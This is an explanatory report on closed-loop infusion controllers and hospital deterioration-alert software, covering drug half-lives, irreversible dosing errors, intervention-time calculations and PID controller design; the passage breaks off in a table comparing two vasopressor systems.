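# Autonomous intravenous dosing and real-time deterioration systems as irreversible AI actions in hospitals

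## Hospital software that advises and hospital software that acts

Two kinds of hospital software can lead to dangerous treatment. One adjusts the flow of an intravenous drug without waiting for a clinician. The other monitors patients' records and alerts staff, who then treat the patient. Automatic infusion is still rare, but many hospitals use alert software.

An intravenous infusion is a continuous flow of fluid, usually carrying a drug, through a thin tube into a vein. An infusion pump drives the flow. Some pumps push the plunger of a syringe, and others squeeze fluid along a tube from a hanging bag. A nurse or doctor enters a rate and the pump maintains it. Because the drug goes straight into the blood, it can start to work within a minute or so. This makes infusion useful for fast, powerful drugs, but a wrong rate can also do harm quickly.

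Pumps deliver drugs by volume. The 2022 *Report on the Deliberation Results* from PMDA, Japan's medical-device regulator, gives the usual rate of propofol, a drug that keeps patients asleep during surgery, as 4 to 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per hour. At the standard strength of 10 milligrams per millilitre, a 70-kilogram patient needs 28 to 70 millilitres an hour. Barcode checks, such as those Medical Device Network describes for the widely used Alaris pump, help staff confirm that the right drug is going to the right person, but neither these checks nor the infusion rate measures whether the patient is asleep.

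A pump does not always deliver the rate shown on its screen. In October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) updated a recall of tubing sets for the Alaris pump, according to Newsroom America's *FDA Updates BD Alaris Infusion Set Recall, Warns of Worse Pump Performance* (2026). The manufacturer, BD, had found that some sets performed significantly worse than it had claimed, most often at rates below 1 millilitre an hour. The errors are hard to recognise, so staff may not suspect the pump when a patient's condition changes. BD had reported no serious injuries or deaths by August. Any software that controls a pump is subject to the same errors, so a patient may not receive the rate the software sets.

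### Titration, and who does it today

Titration is the repeated adjustment of a drug's dose according to the patient's response, and it is necessary because few patients need the same dose for long. Most adults fall asleep with 2.0 to 2.5 milligrams of propofol per kilogram, but an elderly patient may need much less. The right infusion rate afterwards depends on the patient's condition and the other drugs in use.

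Norepinephrine is the most common vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Staff usually adjust the dose to reach a target mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average blood pressure over a heartbeat. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) summarises evidence that even brief low pressure is associated with kidney injury, heart-muscle injury and death, while high pressure makes the heart need more oxygen and raises the risk of bleeding. Too little or too much insulin is also risky. Severe illness can raise blood sugar even in people without diabetes, as WRAL TechWire's *Startup harnesses AI to improve ICU patient care* explains, but too much insulin can lower it enough to injure the brain.

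People do nearly all of this by hand. During surgery, the anaesthesiologist does it. In the intensive care unit (ICU), it is often done by a nurse working to a target. ICU nurses titrated the vasopressor for the comparison group in three of the six trials that Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues collected. For insulin, the nurse pricks a finger, reads the glucose level, works out a new rate, resets the pump, and repeats the process later. Mibu, Yatabe and Hanazaki, in *Blood glucose control using an artificial pancreas reduces the workload*, count this among the burdens on ICU nurses.

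*Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians typically take more than two minutes to respond once blood pressure drops, and that patients on norepinephrine spend about half of their treatment time outside the target range. The second figure may sound worse than it is, because a pressure slightly above the narrow range counts the same as a dangerous fall. A conference abstract, *Automatic Blood Pressure Control in an Animal Model* (2026), describes a pattern that would produce such a figure, in which clinicians overshoot the target, correct, undershoot and correct again.

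Staffing is the other motive for automation. Japan has about 13,000 anaesthesiologists for about 2.85 million operations under general anaesthesia a year, according to *Development of Robotic Anesthesia System for Circulation Control* (2025), a report from AMED, the country's medical research agency.

### Closed-loop devices and deterioration systems

A closed-loop device measures the patient, computes a change in treatment and delivers it automatically. US regulators call it a physiologic closed-loop controlled device. In an article from the University of California, Irvine, Joseph Rinehart, an anaesthesiologist who is developing one for vasopressors, compares it to an oven that holds the temperature a cook sets. He likens titrating by hand to lighting a fire, blowing it out and watching a thermometer. The comparison slightly understates the difficulty, because a patient's response to a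 drug can change during treatment.

The loop has a sensor, a controller and a pump. The controller is the algorithm that turns measurements into dose commands. After each command, the sensor measures how the patient's body responds, and the cycle repeats. For blood pressure, the sensor may be an arm cuff that inflates once a minute or a catheter in an artery that registers every beat. Felippe and colleagues argue that the choice of sensor limits the rest of the loop, since no controller can make up for a missing or misleading measurement.

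Engineers were already building closed loops for dangerously high blood pressure in the 1970s. *Evaluation of a Novel Artificial Pancreas* (Tsukamoto, Kinoshita and colleagues) notes that Japanese hospitals have used a bedside "artificial pancreas" for blood sugar since 1987. AsisTIVA, a more recent system from the Japanese company Nihon Kohden, simultaneously runs the pumps for the anaesthetic propofol, the painkiller remifentanil and the muscle relaxant rocuronium. It uses two measurements. The bispectral index summarises the patient's brain waves as a number from 0 (no activity) to 100 (fully awake). The train-of-four count is the number of muscle twitches, out of four, that follow four small electrical pulses to a nerve. *Anesthesia management using ROP-1680 AsisTIVA* (Kawanishi, Yonezawa and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software adjusts the drugs to keep the bispectral index at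 45 and the train-of-four count at 1.

A deterioration system is software that continuously estimates a hospital patient's risk of becoming seriously worse and alerts staff, but it has no pump. In May 2026 Bayesian Health (2026) announced FDA clearance for a system that flags sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and described it as the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to be cleared. According to Medical Device Network, the software works out a baseline from the patient's full record and looks for meaningful departures from it. BioWorld's *Clew Medical receives FDA clearance for ICU device that predicts hemodynamic instability* describes another cleared product, which warns of failing circulation in ICU patients eight hours ahead. Both products display their warnings as flags on a screen.

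### What "AI" means in these products

The label covers three quite different things, and evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

Many closed-loop devices use a fixed formula, written by engineers, to convert the gap between target and measurement into a dose. Anyone can inspect the formula. AsisTIVA is somewhat more elaborate. During the operation it keeps refitting a curve that links the propofol concentration to the patient's brain-wave index, though people chose the form of the curve in advance. PMDA described the method as imitating part of what anaesthesiologists already do, and as resting on no new principle. Engineers can calculate or simulate how such a formula will behave when measurements are late or noisy. Researchers have compared several of these controllers with hand titration in randomised trials.

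Many deterioration systems are learned models, whose parameters are set using the records of past patients. They are usually evaluated by how well their predictions matched what happened to patients, but a model that predicts well in one hospital may not do so in the next. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that US hospitals widely adopted a sepsis model from the records company Epic, and that later evaluations found it much less accurate than Epic's marketing claimed. Epic counters that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes, and that a newer version performs better.

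Language-model agents are programs that use a large language model to carry out multi-step tasks. The same article describes a pilot in Utah that renews prescriptions and an agent called Sofiya that phones heart patients before a procedure at Mount Sinai hospital in New York. The director of the unit using Sofiya credits it with saving more than 200 nursing hours in five months, but a Mount Sinai nurse testified that nurses must still check its work. This evidence has little bearing on whether an agent could safely run a norepinephrine pump, because it concerns workload in a task where there is usually time to call again after a mistake.

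### One patient, five degrees of automation

There is no single agreed scale of autonomy for hospital software. Felippe and colleagues describe a range from advisory systems, through systems that wait for a clinician's confirmation, to highly autonomous ones with an emergency override. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)*, a research project on self-adjusting infusions in intensive care, used four scenarios. The five steps below divide the range a little more finely.

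A hypothetical patient is in the ICU after bowel surgery. She is receiving norepinephrine, and her doctor wants her mean arterial pressure (MAP) at 65 millimetres of mercury or above. Over ten minutes, it falls from 72 to 58.

| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Displays a risk | Shows a rising risk of dangerously low pressure | Looks for the cause, chooses a treatment and gives it |
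| 2. Recommends a dose | Suggests raising the norepinephrine from 6 to 9 millilitres an hour | Decides, then resets the pump by hand |
| 3. Prepares an order | Fills in the new rate and holds it for confirmation | Approves or rejects it |
| 4. Changes the pump under supervision | Raises the rate at once and keeps adjusting it towards 65 | Sets the target, watches, and takes over if necessary |
| 5. Changes the pump and chooses the target | Does the same, but aims for 75 because of her history of high blood pressure | Watches, or reviews the record afterwards |

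Step 3 is the standard case of a human in the loop, where a person must approve each action before it happens. Step 4 puts a human on the loop, which means the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. The line between advice and action falls between these two steps. If everyone left the room, the patient would go on receiving 6 millilitres an hour at any step up to 3, but from step 4 onwards the system would keep changing the dose.

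The steps also differ in how much the staff have to think. If the patient is bleeding internally, somebody at step 1 has to ask why her pressure is falling, and may find the bleed. At step 4 the pump can keep her pressure at 65 for a while as she continues to lose blood, so the reading on the monitor will look fine.

### Where products stood in 2026

HemoSphere Alta, a monitor for patients in surgery and intensive care, sits on the first two steps. BD (2025) launched it as a platform with AI-based predictive algorithms. One feature estimates the likelihood of low blood pressure. The clearance document from FDA (2025) limits this estimate to "reference only" and says clinicians should not base treatment on it alone. Another feature, assisted fluid management, suggests when to give intravenous fluid, and the clinician decides whether to give it. The FDA calls this category an "open loop" recommender,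 meaning that a person has to carry out the suggestion. The insulin software that WRAL TechWire describes is on the same step, since the nurse enters the glucose reading and then changes the pump by hand.

For step 3, Felippe and colleagues discuss "semi-closed-loop" designs and note that waiting for confirmation can bring back some of the delay that automation removes.

AsisTIVA is on step 4. Nihon Kohden began selling it in July 2023, according to AMED. The regulator requires an anaesthesiologist with specific training to supervise and to be able to switch to manual control immediately. The approved use excludes heart surgery, pregnant patients and the most seriously ill. Use has been narrow so far. In early 2025, Kawanishi and colleagues listed three universities with certification, one of them the developer's own. They also call AsisTIVA the only automated program to have become practical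 and commercially viable, but that can be true only within anaesthesia, because the artificial pancreas is also automated and on the market.

Even with AsisTIVA running, the patient in the table would have to wait for the anaesthesiologist to adjust vasopressors and fluids by hand. A companion system for blood pressure has been through a trial of just over 100 patients at four Japanese hospitals, but as of June 2025 Nihon Kohden had not applied for approval. Elsewhere, the evidence on closed-loop vasopressors comes from small studies. The six randomised trials that Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues found had 215 participants in total, and most ran the device for only a few hours.

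None of these infusion products reaches step 5. People set both AsisTIVA's target number and the pressure targets in the vasopressor trials. Research on dosing rules that a computer learns from patient records comes closest to step 5.

Product names are a poor guide to whether software advises or acts. Nihon Kohden first proposed the name "Robotic Anesthesia Software", but PMDA objected that it might suggest a replacement for the anaesthesiologist. The approved name describes pump-control software for "assisting" anaesthesia, and the product drives three pumps. HemoSphere's fluid feature is also called "assisted", but it drives no pumps.

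### When an alert might count as an action

An action is irreversible if, after a certain time, nobody can prevent or repair its harm, even by stopping the action. The time available to intervene runs from the start of a wrong action until correcting it no longer prevents harm. For a closed-loop device, this period begins when the pump changes its rate.

Most deterioration systems only alert staff. An alert does not administer anything to the patient, and a nurse can dismiss it. Taken at face value, then, these systems do not take irreversible actions, and anyone who claims they do has to show how an alert leads to harm.

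A case in Scientific American shows how a hospital protocol can turn an alert into an instruction to treat. Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure and the hospital's system flagged sepsis. The protocol required intravenous fluids after a sepsis flag, and the charge nurse told Hart to start them. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, which meant that her kidneys could not keep up with a large volume of fluid and some of it might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the instruction, citing the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding volume.

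This is one nurse's account of one patient, and the hospital would not comment on it. We cannot tell from it how often staff go along with alerts in this way. But it does show that the people between an alert and a treatment may add less protection than an organisation chart suggests. The protocol had already defined what the alert meant, and one of the two nurses was ready to go ahead. If Hart had complied, the time left to intervene would have depended on the fluid and the patient's kidneys. Dismissing the alert would not have removed fluid that had already reached her lungs.

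## Why some doses cannot be undone

Stopping a pump ends the delivery of a drug, but the drug already in the patient stays until the body clears it. Its effect may end sooner or later than that, and any injury it has caused may be permanent. People can mean the drug, its effect or the injury when they call a dose irreversible. The drug and its effect nearly always pass. A wrong dose is an irreversible action if it causes lasting injury, and the patient is at risk of that injury for as long as the drug or its effect persists.

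### How long a drug stays in the blood

A drug's half-life is the time its concentration in the blood takes to fall by half. If the concentration is C0 when the pump stops, then after a time t it is

C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/half-life)

Sun Pharma's *Norepinephrine Bitartrate Inj 4 mg 4 mL PI* (2021), a US drug label, lists a half-life of about 2.4 minutes for norepinephrine. About 24% of the original concentration is left five minutes after the pump stops, and about 6% after ten minutes. The Canadian monograph *MYXREDLIN (Insulin Human in 0.9% Sodium Chloride Injection)* lists a median half-life of 29 minutes for intravenous insulin once an infusion ends. Insulin therefore takes an hour to fall to 24% and two hours to fall to 6%.

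The same arithmetic applies when somebody changes the rate. The concentration moves halfway to its new level in one half-life and three quarters of the way in two. Freebairn and Hollander (2019), in *Incidence of hypotension according to the discontinuation order of vasopressors*, used this to question a study of patients coming off two vasopressors. The study had found more low blood pressure an hour after reductions in norepinephrine than after reductions in vasopressin. But vasopressin has a half-life of 30 minutes, so a quarter of its change was still to come, while norepinephrine had almost settled, even using the longest half-life they cite, 6.8 minutes. Vasopressin may have looked safer partly because its concentration was still falling. Staff had also cut norepinephrine by a third and vasopressin by only a tenth.

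The formula treats the body as a single well-mixed tank, which describes propofol poorly. The drug's FDA label uses three compartments: the blood, tissues that fill quickly and tissues that fill slowly. After an hour of anaesthesia, the level in the blood drops promptly when the infusion stops, partly because the drug is still moving into other tissues. After a ten-day infusion, those tissues hold a large store, and the final half-life is one to three days. Patients can still wake within 10 to 15 minutes if staff have trimmed the dose every day. If staff have kept the rate too high, propofol returns to the blood from fat and muscle and delays waking. A rate that was right at the start can also become an overdose, because after a very long infusion staff may have to cut it by as much as half to keep the blood level constant.

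### When the effect starts and ends

Norepinephrine stops raising blood pressure one to two minutes after the infusion ends, according to Sun Pharma. Based on its half-life, more than half of the drug is still in the blood at that point. Heparin, which prevents clotting, is less predictable. Its FDA label reports no relationship between how fast its concentration falls and how fast its effect on clotting wears off.

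Insulin takes time to act. In the study behind the Canadian monograph, researchers infused insulin at a steady rate and gave volunteers just enough glucose to keep their blood sugar constant, so the amount of glucose showed how strongly the insulin was working. Insulin levels rise as soon as an infusion starts, but the volunteers needed no glucose for about 18.5 minutes, and their need then kept growing until 5.4 hours into the infusion. Someone who checked a patient's blood sugar 15 minutes after a wrong dose could easily conclude that nothing was wrong.

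Opioids, strong painkillers such as fentanyl, can slow or stop breathing. Pfizer's *fentanyl citrate injection, USP VIAL, AMPULE Clinical Pharmacology* reports the greatest effect on breathing 5 to 15 minutes after a single intravenous dose. According to the label reproduced in PrescriberPoint's *Get your patient on Fentanyl Citrate*, this effect can also outlast the pain relief. Anyone who adjusts fentanyl doses by pain alone may therefore give another dose while the last one is still suppressing the patient's breathing.

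Because of these delays, a patient on an infusion has usually received some drug that has yet to act. *Micro- and macrocirculatory effects of norepinephrine on anaesthesia-induced hypotension*, a small study, found that a quick injection of norepinephrine had its greatest effect on mean arterial pressure after 52 seconds, while a continuous infusion took 260 seconds to bring the pressure to a plateau. If a nurse or a controller sees little change during those four minutes or so and raises the rate again, the new increase adds to one that has not yet taken full effect. The FDA propofol label recommends waiting three to five minutes between adjustments for this reason.

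The tubing adds its own delay. The hospital unit described in *Predictors of haemodynamic instability during the changeover of norepinephrine infusion pumps* diluted norepinephrine so that infusions would start at more than 2 millilitres an hour, which shortened the wait before the drug reached the patient. If the line holds half a millilitre (an assumed figure), fresh drug takes 15 minutes to pass through it at 2 millilitres an hour and 3 minutes at 10.

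### Antidotes, rescue and lasting injury

An antidote can end a drug's effect early, but it takes time and may carry risks. Each milligram of protamine neutralises about 100 units of heparin, and Pfizer's *Prescribing Information* for heparin allows no more than 50 milligrams of protamine in any ten minutes. At that rate, an excess of 20,000 units would take 40 minutes to neutralise, or a little under 30 allowing for the heparin the body clears in that time. Protamine can also cause a severe fall in blood pressure.

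Glucose raises blood sugar but does not remove the insulin. When the insulin's effect peaked in the study, a 70-kilogram person would have needed about 53 grams of glucose an hour, so a single 25-gram injection would have lasted less than half an hour. The US insulin label, which Medthority reproduces, warns that low blood sugar can return after the patient seems to have recovered.

| Drug | Half-life | Delay | Antidote or rescue | Possible lasting injury | Source |
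|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norepinephrine | 2.4 minutes | Steady effect within 5 minutes | Stop or reduce it; phentolamine if it leaks into tissue | Gangrene; tissue death around a leak | Sun Pharma |
| Propofol | 1 to 3 days after a ten-day infusion | Sleep within 40 seconds of an injection | No antidote listed; ventilation, fluids, vasopressors | Harm from cardiac arrest or stopped breathing | FDA |
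| Insulin | 29 minutes | Onset 18.5 minutes; peak 5.4 hours into an infusion | Glucose or glucagon | Permanent brain impairment | *MYXREDLIN*, Medthority |
| Fentanyl | Early phases of 1.7 and 13 minutes, then a slower one | Breathing slowest after 5 to 15 minutes | Naloxone or nalmefene; ventilation | Harm from lack of oxygen | Pfizer, PrescriberPoint |
| Heparin | About 30 minutes | Peak level after 2 to 4 hours if injected under the skin | Protamine | Harm from bleeding | Pfizer, FDA |

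A short half-life does not make a drug safe. Norepinephrine has the shortest half-life in the table, yet patients given high or prolonged doses have lost fingers and toes to gangrene. If it leaks out of the vein, it can kill the surrounding tissue by cutting off the blood supply. Staff have longer to respond to a leak, because phentolamine injected into the area within 12 hours restores blood flow immediately. Sun Pharma still advises injecting it as soon as possible.

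Drugs that dissolve clots, such as alteplase, are an extreme case. Unlike heparin, which only hinders new clotting, they break down existing clots, including any that are sealing a damaged vessel. If the patient then bleeds into the brain, clearing the drug from the blood will not restore the brain tissue that the bleed has destroyed.

### Working out the time left to intervene

When a wrong dose begins, the time left to intervene is the time until lasting harm, less the time the effect will take to fade. Every delay in responding then uses some of it up. What remains is

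time left = time until lasting harm − time to detect − time to notice − time to act − time for the effect to fade

Detection means a sensor or test registers the problem, and noticing means a person becomes aware of it. A positive answer means the correction works before lasting harm occurs.

Suppose the patient recovering from bowel surgery should be getting 9 millilitres of norepinephrine an hour, but the controller sets the pump to 90. The Canadian label, *LEVOPHED (norepinephrine bitartrate injection USP)*, warns that overdoses can produce dangerously high blood pressure. It doesn't give the time until permanent damage, which would vary between patients, so this example assumes ten minutes. A catheter in her artery triggers an alarm after one minute. A nurse notices two minutes later and takes another minute to correct the pump, and the excess effect fades two minutes after that.

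If a pump mistakenly gives a patient 10 units of insulin in a few seconds, stopping it achieves nothing because the whole dose is already in. *Recent Progresses in Non-Dialysis Chronic Kidney Disease Patients with Hyperkalemia*, a review that covers insulin as a treatment for high potassium, reports low blood sugar between 60 and 150 minutes after 10 units, with a mean of 90. In this example, low blood sugar is assumed to occur at 60 minutes and brain injury to become permanent an hour later. Somebody is also assumed to take five minutes to see the test result and five more to give glucose, which needs ten minutes to work.

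| Case (all times in minutes) | Lasting harm | Detect | Notice | Act | Fade or rescue | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norepinephrine, arterial catheter | 10 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine, arm cuff every 5 minutes | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Insulin, glucose test every 15 minutes | 120 | 75 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Insulin, glucose test every hour | 120 | 120 | 5 | 5 | 10 | −20 |
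| Insulin, wrong dose spotted in the pump's log | 120 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 95 |

The detection times for the cuff and the glucose tests assume the worst case, in which the problem appears just after a check, but the intervals between checks are realistic. Sun Pharma recommends measuring blood pressure every five minutes once it reaches the target. *Management of hyperkalemia* recommends hourly glucose tests for four to six hours after insulin treatment for high potassium, though that advice is for an intended dose, which patients normally receive with glucose.

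These margins depend heavily on the assumed times to lasting harm. If the norepinephrine patient had a weakened blood vessel that burst after five minutes, the response would come a minute too late even with the arterial catheter. If brain injury took two hours of low blood sugar instead of one, hourly tests would leave 40 minutes to spare. Many patients would also escape harm. At one US centre, 19.5% of patients developed low blood sugar after 10 units of insulin and 9.2% after 5, although *Hypoglycaemia due to insulin therapy for the management of hyperkalaemia* cites reports of rates up to 75%.

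The last row probably matters most for design. Insulin leaves far more time to respond than norepinephrine does, but infrequent testing can use up all of that time. A pump's record shows a wrong dose more than an hour before the patient's blood sugar does, but only if a person or system is comparing the record with what the dose should have been.

Sometimes the sensor never detects the problem, as when a patient is bleeding but the pump holds her blood pressure at the target. Norepinephrine can then deprive the kidneys and other tissues of blood flow "despite 'normal' blood pressure", according to the Sun Pharma label. The formula helps here only if somebody is also watching urine output, blood tests or the patient.

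### Stopping can do harm too

Pressing the stop button is itself dangerous when a patient depends on a vasopressor. In its norepinephrine label, Sun Pharma warns that suddenly halting the drug may cause a marked fall in blood pressure, and tells staff to reduce the rate gradually while giving fluids. It also tells them to discontinue the drug after an overdose, so staff have to know which situation they are in. If a badly positioned pressure sensor reads far too high, a patient who still needs the full dose may appear to have been overdosed.

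Norepinephrine also wears off faster than an infusion can replace it. The effect disappears in one or two minutes, while a new infusion took more than four to reach its plateau in the anaesthesia study. Suppose a pump halts and severe low blood pressure would cause lasting harm ten minutes later. It again takes one minute to detect, two to notice and one to act, and the restarted drug needs 260 seconds to take full effect. That leaves less than two minutes. A quick injection would save a little over three minutes, if somebody has one ready.

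With other drugs, an interruption takes longer to cause harm. A person with type 1 diabetes whose insulin stops may develop ketoacidosis, a potentially fatal build-up of acid in the blood, but the first symptoms usually appear over hours or days. Propofol's timescale is somewhere in between. A patient who has had it for an hour wakes quickly when it stops, which is a serious problem if the operation is still going on and a muscle relaxant is preventing movement.

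Continuing at the old rate is no safer in general. Felippe and colleagues warn that when communication between the controller and the pump fails, the pump may keep following an outdated command. If the patient is getting worse, the dose becomes less suitable with every minute. The choice of fallback mode, the state a closed-loop device enters after detecting a fault, is therefore a medical decision as well as an engineering one. Failing to start treatment can be just as irreversible, whether because a controller responded slowly or because an alarm never came.

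### What automation changes

A nurse who types 90 instead of 9 gives the same overdose as software that makes the same error, and the patient's body clears it no faster. The irreversibility of a drug is therefore not by itself an argument against automating its dosing. Automated dosing has to be compared with hand titration, which is slow and often misses its target. But automation does change how errors arise and spread.

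Speed is the most obvious change, and much of it is welcome. Felippe and colleagues put the delay between detecting a change in pressure and the treatment taking effect at 10 to 30 seconds for controllers with an arterial catheter, while a clinician typically takes more than two minutes to respond. The shorter figure must refer to when the effect begins, since the same review allows three to five minutes for a change in a norepinephrine infusion to act. Still, a controller can start correcting a fall in pressure before most people would have reached the pump, and it can respond to a false reading just as fast.

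Software also repeats its decisions far more often. The experimental controller in *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, tested in animals, infuses for four seconds, pauses for one second to measure the pressure, and sets a new rate. It makes 52 decisions in the 260 seconds that a norepinephrine infusion needs to reach its plateau. These frequent checks help correct dosing mistakes when the sensor is accurate, but if the sensor always reads too low, the controller can make the same mistake 52 times before the first one has taken full effect.

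FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) asks manufacturers to consider how patients could be affected when a controller applies a dosing rule more often than it was applied in testing. For example, researchers might test a rule by having staff apply it once an hour, and a manufacturer might then build a controller that applies it much more often. The document also warns that people who move from giving treatment to supervising it may lose track of the patient's condition. A nurse who did not raise the dose herself may not know to look for its effects, and so may take longer to notice them.

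Finally, copies of the same software share the same flaws. A nurse's typing error affects one patient, but a unit-conversion error in a controller could be present at every bed that uses it. One update can remove that error everywhere, which is not possible with typing errors, but the manufacturer has to find it first. If the error appears only in unusual patients, each hospital may see a single unexplained spike in blood pressure and have no reason to suspect the pump.

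## How an automatic infusion controller sets a dose and how it fails

A controller that adjusts a vasopressor repeatedly takes a blood-pressure reading, compares it with the target, calculates a new infusion rate and sends it to the pump. The calculation is usually simple. Several of the failures below begin before the calculation, with a bad or outdated reading.

### From the artery to the pump

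*Computer-controlled closed-loop norepinephrine infusion system for automated control of mean arterial pressure* (Sasaki, Kawada and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller for anaesthetised dogs. A catheter in an artery of the dog's foot connects through fluid-filled tubing to a transducer, which converts pressure into an electrical signal. A computer samples the signal 200 times a second and smooths it with a filter, so that one odd heartbeat does not change the dose. The filter has a time constant of 10 seconds, so after a sudden change in pressure, the smoothed value moves about 63% of the way to the new pressure in 10 seconds and 95% in 30.

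Every two seconds, the software subtracts the smoothed pressure from the target of 60 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) and converts the difference into a norepinephrine rate, up to a maximum of 1 microgram per kilogram per minute. If the pressure is more than 10 mmHg above the target, the pump stops. When the pump is running, the drug enters a vein and narrows the blood vessels, which changes the pressure at the catheter.

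The researchers tested the system on six beagles by turning up the anaesthetic gas, which lowers blood pressure. Without the controller, mean arterial pressure fell to a median of 41 mmHg. With it, the pressure still fell to 47 mmHg before the drug took effect, then recovered to 58 mmHg. The same settings worked better for some dogs than for others. In the last 15 minutes of the half-hour test, three dogs stayed within 5 mmHg of the target the whole time, but one was within that range only 63% of the time.

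Felippe and colleagues put the total delay at 2 to 4 minutes for a loop that uses an arm cuff, compared with 10 to 30 seconds for the best systems that use an arterial catheter. Almost all of the cuff system's delay comes from measuring blood pressure and waiting for the drug to work, with computing adding almost nothing. A cuff that inflates once a minute can detect a fall in blood pressure up to a minute late. An injection of phenylephrine, a vasopressor often used in caesarean sections, then takes one to three minutes to work. The arterial catheter is certainly faster, but the two ranges exaggerate the difference because the shorter one covers only the start of the drug's effect.

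### On–off and proportional controllers

The simplest controller works like a basic thermostat. Ngan Kee, Tam and colleagues (2007), in *Closed-loop feedback computer-controlled infusion of phenylephrine for maintaining blood pressure*, used one for women having caesareans under spinal anaesthesia, an injection near the spinal cord that numbs the lower body and often lowers blood pressure. The pump gave 100 micrograms of phenylephrine a minute whenever the woman's systolic pressure (the peak pressure in each heartbeat) was at or below its normal level, and nothing when it was above. About 95% of readings stayed within 20% of normal. But a pump that is always either off or at its full rate tends to make the pressure swing above and below the target.

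A proportional controller gives more drug the further the pressure has fallen. The same group's next rule was

rate in millilitres an hour = (10 − error%) × 3, limited to between 0 and 60

error% = 100 × (measured pressure − baseline pressure) / baseline pressure

The table applies it to a woman whose baseline is 120 mmHg, with phenylephrine at 100 micrograms per millilitre.

| Systolic reading | Error% | Formula gives (ml/h) | Pump runs at (ml/h) | Phenylephrine (micrograms/min) |
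|---|---|---|---|---|
| 138 | +15 | −15 | 0 | 0 |
| 132 | +10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 126 | +5 | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| 120 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| 114 | −5 | 45 | 45 | 75 |
| 108 | −10 | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| 96 | −20 | 90 | 60 | 100 |

The pump runs at half its maximum rate even when the pressure is exactly normal, which makes sense here because spinal anaesthesia would be expected to lower the pressure without the drug. Because the rate is capped, a woman whose pressure is 96 gets no more drug than a woman whose pressure is 108.

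If a programmer reversed the sign of the error by subtracting the measured pressure from the baseline, the pump would stop at 108 and run at full speed at 132. The controller would then push the pressure further in whichever direction it had already moved.

Even with the right sign, a proportional rule often settles slightly off target. Suppose this woman needs 45 millilitres an hour to keep her pressure steady. The rule gives 45 only when her pressure is 5% low, so her pressure will stay at about 114. If it rose to the target of 120, the pump would slow to 30 and her pressure would fall again.

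### PID controllers

A proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller fixes this by adding two more terms. The integral term grows for as long as a gap persists, so a small shortfall eventually produces a larger dose. The derivative term responds to how fast the gap is changing, so a rapid fall produces a larger dose before the pressure gets very low. In the dog system, with e standing for the target minus the measured pressure, the equation is

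rate = Kp × (e + Ki × ∫e dt + Kd × de/dt)

Here e has the opposite sign to the error in the phenylephrine rule. Kp is 0.004 micrograms per kilogram per minute for each mmHg, Ki is 0.006 per second and Kd is 96 seconds.

Suppose a dog's pressure falls steadily from 60 to 50 over 100 seconds. The gap is now 10. It has averaged 5 over 100 seconds, so the integral is 500, and multiplying by Ki gives 3. The gap is growing by 0.1 mmHg a second, and multiplying by Kd gives 9.6. The three terms add up to 22.6, which Kp converts to a rate of about 0.09 micrograms per kilogram per minute. If the pressure then levels off at 50, the derivative term disappears and the rate drops to about 0.05. After that it climbs by about 0.014 a minute as the integral grows. (The real controller would respond more strongly, because it first exaggerates any sizeable shortfall. It treats a gap of 10 as 20.)

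PID controllers for patients usually add rules to the equation. Joosten, Alexander and colleagues (2019), in *Feasibility of closed-loop titration of norepinephrine infusion*, tested one on 20 patients during or after major surgery. Its rules limited the infusion rate and how quickly the rate could change. Over about 65 hours, the controller changed the rate 11,576 times, typically three times a minute. Nobody could make changes that often by hand or check each one individually.

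### Measuring how well a controller works

Researchers usually score controllers with two numbers. Both start from the performance error, which is the percentage by which each reading differs from the target. The median absolute performance error (MDAPE) is the median size of these errors, ignoring whether they are high or low. Wobble measures how much the pressure fluctuates around its own usual level:

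MDAPE = median of |error|

wobble = median of |error − the patient's median error|

The next table compares three invented patients with a target of 100.

| Patient | Readings | MDAPE | Wobble |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 108, 109, 110, 111, 112 | 10% | 1% |
| B | 90, 110, 90, 110, 100 | 10% | 10% |
| C | 40, 109, 110, 111, 112 | 11% | 1% |

Patient A's readings are steady but too high, while Patient B's swing above and below the target. Patient C's fell dangerously to 40, yet C's scores are almost the same as A's because a median barely responds to one extreme value. This is a serious weakness when harm is irreversible, since a single bad episode may injure the patient. A study that reports MDAPE should also report the worst readings and how long they lasted.

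Felippe and colleagues report an MDAPE of 6.0% for the on–off controller, 4.4% to 5.4% for proportional controllers and 3% to 5% for PID controllers. The PID studies also used arterial catheters and different patients, so their better scores may be due as much to the sensor as to the control equation.

### DIVA and ADIVA

Some controllers choose between drugs as well as doses. Sng, Tan and Sia (2014), in *Closed-loop double-vasopressor automated system vs manual bolus vasopressor to treat hypotension*, introduced one for caesareans. Later versions are called DIVA ("double intravenous vasopressor automated"). When systolic pressure fell below 90% of baseline, the system injected phenylephrine. Because phenylephrine can slow the heart, the system gave ephedrine instead if the heart rate was below 60 beats per minute. Ephedrine raises blood pressure without slowing the heart in the same way.

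The Singapore group then built an advanced version, ADIVA, which calculated whether blood pressure had been rising or falling over the previous ten seconds. It injected the drug quickly if the pressure was falling and slowly if it was rising. *Evaluating an advanced double intravenous vasopressor automated system to treat hypotension* (Tan, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023) compared the two versions in a randomised trial with 94 women. Both versions took their readings from a finger cuff that estimates blood pressure at every heartbeat.

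| Systolic pressure, as a share of baseline | DIVA | ADIVA |
|---|---|---|
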